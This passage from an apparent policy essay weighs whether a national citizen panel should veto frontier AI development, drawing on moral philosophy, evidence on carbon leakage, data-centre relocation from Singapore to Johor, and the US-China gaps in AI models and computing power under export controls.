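Glover himself answers the excuse by looking more closely at the results of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful instead, makes the field slightly less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive colleagues for years, and may become less honest outside work too. A country that refuses could similarly move researchers and chips to safety work, and would be more credible when it asked others to stop. Glover concedes that these side effects won't always be enough, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

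Glover is much more critical of the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each want to steal a villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans, but have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but together the thefts leave every villager hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm done to each villager. Hazards from separate AI developers add up in the same way, so a country with a small AI industry can't excuse its contribution by pointing out that most of the world's risk comes from elsewhere.

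### Replaceability and complicity

Politicians often use George's dilemma to defend arms exports. Tony Blair said in 2002 that if Britain closed its defence industry, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* treats his remark as a typical case. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen calls this reasoning the inconsequence argument and replies that sales to such regimes do harm their victims.

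Sometimes, though, the replacement is worse. In the early 2000s campaigners pushed the Canadian company Talisman to leave Sudan, where oil revenue was paying for a civil war. The Indian company that bought Talisman's stake was less open to pressure over human rights. Canada, which had regularly raised abuses with the Sudanese government, also lost influence.

The comparison is also easy to get wrong. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises simply comparing a person with whoever would take the job instead, because one replacement sets off a chain of others. If George takes the post, the zealous chemist will look for another one. He might do the same damage at a second weapons laboratory, or he might end up making fertiliser. George can't know how much good accepting would do unless he knows which. Similarly, a foreign developer that takes up blocked work has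 to get the chips and staff from somewhere. If it takes them from an equally dangerous project of its own, the danger abroad hardly rises.

MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. Supporters of a veto therefore can't say that only utilitarians need to worry about whether it makes a difference.

The legal philosopher John Gardner accepts that results matter but thinks the arms dealer has a lame excuse when he says a competitor would make the sales anyway. In *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007), he distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who contribute to someone else's wrong. The dealer is a principal in his own sales. If he stopped and a competitor stepped in, he would be at most an accomplice in the competitor's sales. He therefore can't subtract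 the competitor's sales from his own and claim he makes no difference. He can cite the competitor's sales as a justification only if he sells arms in order to prevent them, and most dealers plainly don't.

The same test is useful for governments and AI companies. If a country kept building only to prevent more careless developers from doing the work, it would presumably spend heavily on safety and offer to stop if its rivals did. President Trump gives a different reason when he talks of winning. Amodei's fear of leaving AI to authoritarian powers and his support for a slower pace come closer to what Gardner requires.

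Gardner's test doesn't always favour refusal. He sympathises with people who think everyone should care equally about preventing wrongs, whoever commits them. Someone who took George's job to slow the research down, and succeeded, could have a good defence.

### Refusing a risk imposed in one's name

The democratic case for a veto extends the principle of medical consent to whole populations. A surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation without the patient's consent, even if another surgeon would. Frontier AI exposes everyone to a risk that they can't avoid by declining to use it. A government that permits and promotes the work acts in its citizens' name, so they are entitled to say no, even if rival countries carry on. A panel chosen by lottery is one way of asking them.

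This argument establishes who may decide, but not whether the decision is wise. A patient has the right to refuse an operation that would have saved her life. Leakage therefore doesn't take away a panel's authority, but the members need to hear the evidence about it. If they voted for a veto because they wrongly believed it would make them safer, their refusal would be as uninformed as the consent of a patient whose surgeon had hidden the risks.

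The comparison with a patient also fails because a panel refuses on behalf of other people. Someone with an incurable disease might accept the risk for the chance of a treatment, and a majority vote by a hundred strangers would take that choice away. Elected governments also make such choices for people, but voters can remove them afterwards. People abroad, who have no seats on the panel, could make the same objection if the veto put them in more danger.

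### Climate duties when others do not act

Philosophers have argued for years over whether a country must cut its greenhouse gas emissions when others won't. Dialogue Earth's *Why China and the US should stop talking about each other's emissions* argues that every nation has a duty to cut its own emissions and can't excuse itself by pointing to China or India. The Dutch Supreme Court took a similar view in *Urgenda*. As *Judicial assessment of states' action on climate change mitigation* explains, the court upheld a reading of the European Convention on Human Rights that required the state to cut emissions by at least 25%. It rejected other countries' inaction and the small Dutch share of total emissions as excuses.

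Some philosophers think that a country must do more when others do less. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* defends this duty to take up the slack on the grounds that dangerous climate change violates human rights. It grants that the duty is unfair to the countries that step in, but argues that the unfairness is not decisive when others are already failing to do their part. *A Changing Moral Climate* agrees, and adds that the countries that fell short should make up for it in the long run.

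In *Failing international climate politics and the fairness of going first*, Maltais argues that economically powerful states should cut emissions first, to show that a country can do so quickly and stay prosperous. He admits that this could be very expensive, that others probably won't reciprocate soon, and that the effort may be wasted. He still thinks it is fair, because somebody has to create the conditions for an agreement, and capable states can share that burden.

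These arguments support a veto less than they first seem to, because nearly all of them depend on results. A tonne of carbon that one country doesn't emit normally does some good even if nobody else follows, so the usual complaint is that acting alone is unfair or achieves too little. Leakage above 1 is a more serious objection, because the restraint then does harm. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* replies that evidence that cuts are ineffective is missing, and that if they were ineffective, a country could take up the slack in some other way. A country whose AI veto would backfire could likewise pay for safety research and share the findings with its rivals. Maltais's argument could justify a veto that raised risk for a while, but only if the veto made a later agreement more likely.

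### Responsibility for danger abroad

Even if a panel knows that its veto will lead foreign developers to take more risks, the developers are still the ones taking them. In Bernard Williams's example, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless Jim shoots one of them. Williams says that if Jim refuses and the captain replies "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying. A foreign company that blamed a veto for its own recklessness would be lying too.

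The panel still can't disclaim all responsibility. Williams accepts that Jim would be responsible in some sense for the twenty deaths, and that the victims' relatives could truthfully tell him he might have prevented them. Gardner holds that anyone whose action contributes to another person's wrong has something to justify. But he thinks merely failing to prevent a wrong often doesn't make someone an accomplice, mainly because people can control their own conduct better than other people's.

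How much a country contributes to the danger abroad depends on how the danger moves there. If its companies relocate with their staff, chips and unreleased models, the country has supplied the means to keep building and could have stopped much of this with export controls. If it only slows down, it may still supply the models that a rival copies, as the leader does under the risk ceiling in Gan's two-country model. A country that stops completely and keeps its models secure contributes least, though a rival may still speed up because it sees a chance to lead.

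Who is in danger also matters. If the catastrophe would be global, leakage above 1 makes the panel's own citizens less safe too, so they can't defend the veto as self-protection. Other harms, such as an accident at a power plant run by AI, stay mostly in the country where they start. A veto can then move danger from citizens to foreigners, even when leakage is below 1 and the total danger falls. Those foreigners had no say in the veto. Anyone who supports it because nobody should impose a deadly risk on others without asking has to take their objection seriously. A global assembly like the one Landemore proposes could include them as members, but a national panel can only invite them as witnesses.

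### When leakage is low, close to 1 or high

One way to compare moral theories on leakage is by the weight, *w*, they give to danger a country creates itself relative to danger it leads others to create. Leaving aside its other drawbacks, a veto is right if *w* exceeds the leakage. A utilitarian sets *w* at 1, someone who follows the Solzhenitsyn principle without exception sets it at infinity, and many people are somewhere in between.

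When leakage is clearly below 1, everyone in that range agrees that the veto does more good than harm, but they can still disagree about how much to sacrifice for it. A utilitarian would give up the veto if the loss of medicines and growth outweighed the reduction in danger, while somebody with a higher *w* would accept greater losses to keep the country from being the one that creates the danger.

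When leakage is close to 1, a veto hardly changes total danger, and moral reasons can decide the matter. With a leakage of 1.2, for example, a veto slightly raises the world total, but anyone with a *w* above 1.2 would still accept it. A utilitarian would not, unless side effects of the kind Glover describes outweighed the increase. Panels may often be in this position because nobody can measure leakage well. If a panel thinks 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely, its best estimate is 1.

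The theories conflict when leakage is well above 1. For example, the risk ceiling in Gan's model raised the probability of a global catastrophe by 17 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that increase would mean about 1.4 billion more expected deaths. The table gives each view's verdicts.

| View | Verdict when leakage is well above 1 |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, as Smart defends it | No veto, because it increases total harm |
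| Equal concern about all wrongs, whoever commits them (Gardner) | No veto, if the country builds in order to prevent the greater danger |
| Climate-style duties to take up the slack | No veto, but a duty to reduce the danger in some other way |
| Moderate views that forbid some acts until the cost of refusing is too high | Veto up to a limit, which 1.4 billion expected deaths would almost certainly exceed |
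| Williams on integrity | No general rule, since he would let George refuse but probably not Jim |
| The right to refuse an imposed risk | The panel may refuse, but people abroad can make the same complaint about its veto |
| The Solzhenitsyn principle | Veto, whatever others do |
| An absolute ban on imposing such a risk | Veto, whatever others do |

Only the last two views require a veto however high the leakage, and both are difficult to defend for AI. Glover complains that people who believe in absolute bans rarely explain how they decide which acts to ban. A ban on deliberately killing innocent people is clear enough, but a ban on exposing them to any risk of death would rule out driving. An absolutist about AI would have to say how much risk is too much and explain why that limit should hold even when keeping to it exposes the same people to more risk.

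Williams warned that examples like George's leave out other courses of action. George can only take the job or turn it down, but a panel can change the veto. In Gan's model, timing alone can determine whether restraint backfires. A panel that finds the work wrong but expects high leakage should therefore look for a better-timed veto, combined with export controls and tighter security, before deciding how much extra danger to accept for its principles.

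## How much restricted activity moves abroad under carbon rules and data-centre limits

A panel considering a veto would want to know how much of the blocked work would move abroad. No citizen panel has stopped frontier AI development, so nobody has observed how much would move, but economists have studied the same problem for carbon rules.

The carbon leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad that a climate policy causes, divided by the fall in emissions at home. Like risk leakage, it measures harm rather than how much production moves abroad. If a country stopped making steel and foreign plants replaced half of the lost output, emitting twice as much per tonne, the rate would be 100%.

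### How emissions move

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies and describes several ways a carbon price can change emissions elsewhere. The price raises domestic factories' costs, so they lose sales to foreign rivals or their owners build the next plant abroad. It also reduces demand for coal and gas, which lowers world fuel prices and leads other countries to burn more, even if no factory moves. But cleaner technology developed in response to the price can spread abroad and reduce emissions there. If this reduction outweighs the other effects, emissions abroad fall overall, which is called negative leakage.

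Leakage can also be negative within one company. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) models a multinational with sites in Europe and elsewhere. If the foreign sites can easily replace the European ones, a European carbon price shifts production abroad. If they can't, the company's product becomes more expensive, customers buy less of it, and emissions fall at the foreign sites as well as the European ones.

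In this model, leakage can fall and then rise again as the carbon price increases. At a low price, cleaner technology isn't worth buying, and a little production moves abroad. At a higher price, the company invests in cleaner technology and may use it at all its sites, which can make leakage negative. At a very high price, so little production remains in Europe that the investment is less worthwhile, and leakage turns positive again. A veto is most like the very high price, because a developer can't pay to continue the blocked work. Evidence from moderate carbon prices may therefore understate how much AI work a veto would drive abroad.

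The researchers and chips that an AI training ban would free up for rivals are roughly like cheaper fuel, and the safety research that rivals adopt is roughly like cleaner technology.

### What economic models forecast

Most forecasts come from simulations of trade and production. Across 25 simulation studies, Chen and colleagues found leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with an average of 27%. At the average rate, nearly three quarters of the reduction made by a country acting alone would remain after counting increases abroad.

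The forecasts depend heavily on who else takes part. Covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowers the forecast leakage rate by nearly five percentage points. Chen and colleagues cite one model in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts. The carbon price explains almost none of the variation between forecasts.

Leakage can be much higher than average in small countries. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) models Denmark acting alone and puts the leakage from a national carbon tax at about 70%, which it attributes to EU climate policies. Under a shared cap, for example, other countries can use the emission permits that Danish companies no longer need. For the British campaigners who want a binding panel on AI, Denmark's figure is probably a better starting point than the average, since a company with offices in London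 and California could move a project between them.

Leakage above 100% is rare in this literature. Chen and colleagues report a 2021 estimate of 42% for American electricity by Daubanes and co-authors, who warned that extra coal exports and gas production might push the total above 100%.

### What companies did under the EU's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System, launched in 2005, limits the emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and factories. Each must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and companies can trade permits. Smaller plants are exempt, so researchers can compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones.

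Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tracked where 1,122 multinationals produced their emissions from 2007 to 2014. Europe's carbon rule covered 261 of them. These companies already had sites abroad, so moving production should have been easy. If they had moved it to escape the rule, Europe's share of their emissions would have fallen. Compared with the unregulated companies, that share changed by less than half a percentage point a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out leakage above 14%, and regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe. But the study covers only shifts within a company, so it would miss a European steelmaker losing customers to a foreign rival.

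Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) also looked for that kind of leakage in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, matching 149 regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. The regulated companies cut their emissions by 14% in the system's first three years and by 16% from 2008 to 2012, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. They invested in cleaner production, and didn't import more or buy more carbon-intensive inputs.

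A longer study found leakage among the regulated companies' customers. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, followed French manufacturers that buy regulated materials such as steel, cement and glass. For the average manufacturer, the share of their imports of these materials that came from outside the EU rose from 29.7% to 34% after the system began, relative to imports of unregulated goods. The shift became statistically significant only in 2013, eight years after the launch and just after the period that Colmer and colleagues studied, so an evaluation in the first few years would have missed it.

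Chen and colleagues also pooled studies of what happened after carbon markets began, in Europe and elsewhere.

| Possible leakage | Studies pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods | 3 | No significant effect |
| Transfers between a company's own sites | 4 | No significant effect |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | Probably some, but the estimate is too uncertain to exclude zero |
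| Investment in places without the rule | 4 | Significant increase |

The investment result is the most relevant to AI. Existing factories mostly stayed where they were, but some companies put new money elsewhere. Among German companies, the effect was concentrated in those with relatively little fixed capital, which can move easily. China's pilot carbon markets pushed investment into unregulated regions even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne. A frontier developer can't easily move a finished data centre, but it can build the next one in another country. Much of the developer's value also lies in staff and model weights, which can move quickly.

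*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* gives estimates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median leakage rate is about 3%, but the average is 14%, because a few sectors and small open economies have much higher rates. A country can therefore expect little leakage unless its industry is unusually mobile.

### Why the forecasts are higher

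The EU's carbon policy was mild for much of the period these studies cover, so companies had little reason to leave. The carbon price averaged about €10 a tonne in the data on multinationals, and manufacturers received most of their permits free. Energy was also a small part of many companies' costs, and some could pass the carbon price on to customers.

The two kinds of study also measure different things, so the low observed rates don't prove that the forecasts were wrong. Simulations can include the whole economy, so they can count the extra coal that other countries burn when its price falls. A comparison of regulated and unregulated companies can't detect this, because the price falls for everyone. But many simulations assume that capital can't move between countries, so they miss the investment leakage that researchers later observed.

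The low carbon price and free permits matter most for a panel. European companies stayed under a rule that let them keep operating at a modest cost. This is encouraging for a panel that attaches conditions to AI development, but it is little evidence of how companies would respond to a ban.

### Free permits and "AI leakage"

Free permits discourage leakage when a company must keep producing to receive them. Without that requirement, they shouldn't affect where a company produces. Emitting a tonne uses up a permit the company could have sold, so it costs the same whether or not the permit was free.

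Suppose a steel plant emits 180 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a permit for each tonne costs €70. If the plant had to buy every permit, it would pay €12,600. If the government gives it 150 free permits based on its output, it pays only €2,100. It would lose the free permits if it moved abroad, and it still saves €70 for every tonne it cuts.

This protection slows emissions cuts. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reports that industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector, which faced stricter rules.

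Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, apply the idea to AI by proposing an annual limit on the power that companies use to run AI models for customers, with tradable allowances. They expect that having to buy the allowances would make companies relocate, which they call "AI leakage", and they propose giving the allowances away to prevent it. The term refers to companies moving, so it is closer to activity leakage than to risk leakage, and they do not measure how much of it would occur.

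Bornstein and Bedi exclude training from their limit because they think a cap on all AI computation would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". A veto on training would be stricter, and free allowances couldn't soften it without permitting the work it was meant to stop. The nearest equivalent to free allowances would be to pay developers to keep their staff and computers at home and use them for safety research. The payments would have to stop if the company moved, as free allowances do.

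### The EU's border charge

The EU is gradually replacing free permits with the carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on the emissions from making certain imported goods. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Foreign steelmakers that sell in Europe then face similar carbon costs to European ones, so a European company gains less by moving abroad and exporting back.

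The charge has applied since January 2026, but importers haven't paid it yet. They can start buying certificates for their 2026 imports on 1 February 2027 (Silva, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, 2026). The EU has also exempted about 90% of importing companies, mostly small ones (Bundesbank, *Climate policy is costly for firms*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the charge (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026).

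Evidence of the border charge's effects therefore still comes from simulations. Coster and colleagues modelled French manufacturers' purchases with a carbon price of €100 a tonne. Without a border charge, the emissions from making their inputs fell by only 0.4%, partly because they bought more from outside the EU. With the charge, emissions fell by 3.1% and the leakage reversed, but prices rose by 1.4%, compared with 0.9% without it. The model holds French spending constant and leaves out how other countries respond, so it can't show the effect on world emissions.

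The charge does not protect European companies that sell abroad, where their competitors may pay nothing for carbon. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2026), compared four remedies, including export rebates and public money for cleaner plants, and found that none was clearly best. The remedies that protect exporters fastest tend to weaken the incentive to cut emissions.

### A border rule for AI models

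If a panel that controls release blocked a domestic model because of its capabilities, it could also bar companies from selling an equally capable foreign model in the country. Customers then couldn't simply switch to the foreign model, and its developer wouldn't gain their money. A panel that controls only domestic training could stop a domestic company from building a model, but it couldn't stop a foreign company from building a similar one and selling it to the same customers.

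Restricting market access would solve only part of the problem. A blocked AI company, like a European steelmaker, would still lose foreign customers. People could still download foreign models with published weights. And a foreign model could cause a global catastrophe even if it had no customers in the panel's country.

Faivre and Cen (2026) describe a similar trade-off in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. A tax on data centres encourages companies to move their computing to another state or country. A tax on AI services is harder to escape because customers are less mobile, but if it applies only to the use of finished models, it leaves the training that produced them untaxed.

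A border rule could affect training abroad if it also covered how a model was made, as the carbon charge does for steel. The panel's country would admit a foreign model only if its developer had followed the same training limit. It could accept equivalent limits abroad, much as the EU deducts carbon prices already paid elsewhere. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the deductions explicitly include Turkey's carbon market. But inspectors would have to verify how a model was trained inside a foreign data centre, which is harder than estimating a steel plant's emissions.

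Whether foreign developers would comply depends on how much they need the market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, studied when EU rules lead companies to change their products worldwide. Companies are more likely to do so when the market is large, customers keep buying despite higher costs, and making two versions is expensive, especially if the versions have to diverge early in development.

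That reasoning favours a condition on training over a ban on release. A developer that followed a training rule in only one market might have to train two models, so it might prefer to sell one compliant model everywhere. Under a ban on release, it has no compliant version to sell, so it loses those customers but can keep building for others.

Later events partly support the forecast. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes safety commitments for the most capable models. Meta refused, and in 2024 it had kept new image-processing models out of the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules there. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories, and these are the developers that most worry critics of a veto. The EU has therefore influenced documentation and risk management at several leading American developers,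 but they didn't have to give up a model.

### Singapore's pause and Johor

Singapore's limits on data centres are a case closer to AI. In 2019 it stopped approving new data centres because of their demand for electricity and land. It ended the pause in January 2022 but kept strict limits, and in 2023 it chose four operators to build a combined 80 megawatts or so of capacity. In 2024 it had about 1,400 megawatts in total and planned to add at least 300 more.

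Meanwhile, the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. Its capacity rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024, although the 2024 figure includes sites that companies were still building or planning.

Singapore's pause can't explain all of Johor's data-centre growth, even though the growth looks like leakage. Johor offered cheaper land and power, and worldwide demand for AI computing surged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the formal pause was already over. Singapore's continuing limits probably still sent some projects across the border. How many depends on what Singapore would have built without the limits, which nobody can observe.

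Johor's growth is a poor measure of activity leakage. Suppose Singapore's limits stopped 400 megawatts of new capacity by 2024 and all of it went to Johor. Leakage would be 100%, but it would account for less than a third of Johor's growth. If only 100 of the 400 megawatts had moved, leakage would be 25%, and Johor would still have grown rapidly. Critics of a veto could make the same mistake by attributing all later growth in foreign AI to it.

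The case does show that companies can build data centres in a neighbouring country within a few years and serve many of the same customers. Companies could easily escape a veto on training inside a country's borders by building abroad. A law could instead bind domestic companies wherever they train.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could help enforce such a law. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies check their customers' identities, record how much computing power each customer uses and cut off those who break the rules. But Heim and colleagues warn that AI work would move to places with weaker oversight unless other countries adopted the scheme too.

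### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate wherever a factory emits it, and inspectors can measure emissions in tonnes. The risk from AI has no agreed unit of measurement and depends on how careful the developer is.

The carbon figures can still show how much more dangerous foreign developers would have to be for a veto to backfire. If blocked AI work moved abroad at the rates below, the break-even danger would be 1 divided by the share that moves, as in the first worked example.

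| Share of blocked work that moves abroad | Source of the figure | Break-even danger abroad, relative to home |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Median for manufacturing in 49 countries | 33 times |
| 14% | Most that the data on multinationals allow | 7 times |
| 27% | Average forecast from simulations | 3.7 times |
| 70% | Model of Denmark acting alone | 1.4 times |

At the lower rates, the veto could backfire only if the foreign developer were extremely careless. At Denmark's rate, it could backfire even if that developer were only slightly more dangerous than the domestic one. The table leaves out the timing effects in Gan's two-country model, in which a veto can backfire even if no work moves abroad.

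Concentrating activity in fewer places can also change the total harm. *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation* (Martiradonna, 2026) models industry that pollutes more per unit of output where it is densely packed, so moving factories into one region raises total emissions even if total production stays the same. A veto could have a similar effect in AI if it led scattered foreign researchers to join one large project more capable than any of their own. But one project may be easier to inspect than several, which could reduce the harm instead.

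Governments also have more time to notice and correct carbon leakage, because emissions build up over decades. The EU started its carbon market in 2005, researchers found a significant shift in French imports starting in 2013, and the border charge began in 2026. A single AI catastrophe could happen before anyone had measured the leakage, so a panel would need its border rule and relocation controls in place when the veto began.

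Carbon studies average the behaviour of hundreds or thousands of companies, while only a few develop frontier AI. One company's decision to move could raise activity leakage from almost zero to a large share of the blocked work, so an average from manufacturing is a weak forecast for AI. Having so few developers also makes a common rule more practical. In the model that Chen and colleagues cite, adding China to the EU's climate efforts nearly eliminated one kind of leakage. A shared AI limit between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers.

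## Whether rival developers could take over the work, and how careful they are

If the United States stopped frontier AI work, Chinese developers would be best placed to take it up. Their best models are a few months behind the best American ones, but their computing power is years behind.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the gap between these open-weight models and closed ones, whose weights stay with the company, roughly shows how far China is from the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as each open model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1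 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 now led with 368.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 at its release in January 2025, so Raschka's figures don't show Chinese developers falling further behind.

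Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks probably measure the gap better.

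All these figures describe models that outsiders can use. If Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger unreleased models, as Mills reported, American developers would be more than three months ahead when a halt began, provided nobody stole those models.

### How far behind Chinese computing is

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They identified the cooling units at each building and worked out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

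Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The Huawei Horinger data centre has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as many. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028, which is still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

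The shortage extends well beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Google's chips are another large American source of computing power. Broadcom shipped enough of these chips in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about as much as China's entire stock of computing power at the end of 2025, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

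The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 14-fold gap is nearly three years of growth and a 25-fold gap is three and a half.

### Why both gaps are real

Waiting for methods to improve explains little of the difference. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a developer that waits three months needs only about 24% less computation.

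A better explanation is that a developer can train one good model without the world's largest data centre. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and to try ideas that fail. A follower can concentrate its chips on approaches that others have shown to work.

Horinger also understates how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because much of it is abroad. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China. Those chips were vital in training Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model that Raschka ranked first.

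Followers also copy a leading model by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. They still need a capable model to start from, and distillation tends to bring that model close to the original more easily than past it.

Parekh writes that Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models carry a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In October, DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated that the American lead would widen to nine months, from three to six, if they could no longer use distillation at all. This estimate is the closest thing to a measurement of the copying that Gan had to assume, but it is an internal guess reported second-hand, and it leaves out published papers, departing staff and theft.

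Once the leader stops, the model gap is the better guide to how soon Chinese developers could match what American companies already sell, since those models and the papers behind them would still be available to copy. To go further, Chinese developers would have to run their own experiments, so the computing gap would matter more. This helps explain why the forecasts of catch-up time, at six to twelve months, are longer than the lag Raschka measured. A panel worried mainly about systems far stronger than today's should therefore pay more attention to chips than to benchmark scores, and consider whether its own veto would send chips abroad.

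### What American export controls forbid

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep advanced chips from China. These controls are the closest existing test of whether a government can stop frontier AI from spreading.

US controls on chip exports to China have not moved steadily in one direction. In January 2026 the government began reviewing, case by case, applications to export Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its newest. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

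Beijing had also been withholding approval for large-scale imports of the chips, so about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those chips would have added nearly a third to China's stock at the end of 2025.

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, as long as neither the owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this "a path of least resistance". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, narrowed it with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the main changes:

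- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold works out at about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent.

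Malaysia's inclusion brings in the Johor data centres that grew so quickly after Singapore's pause.

### How many chips get through

Prosecutors and journalists had documented nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI started from these cases and, because much smuggling goes undetected, estimated the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

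Other methods also suggest that smuggling is substantial, but they don't narrow the range much. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted chips through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

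A single company can account for a large part of the trade. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented servers to Alibaba and others. That is more than three times the roughly 40,000 H200s that had entered mainland China under licence by November 2026, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, it couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

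Renting may be the larger route. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast in the South China Morning Post that China would have remote access to 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign computing in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November rule has probably made the 2027 figure too high. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together supply almost half of China's AI computing.

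### Whether the controls delayed China or spurred it on

Supporters of the controls point to the quantity of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei can't meet demand even in China and has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

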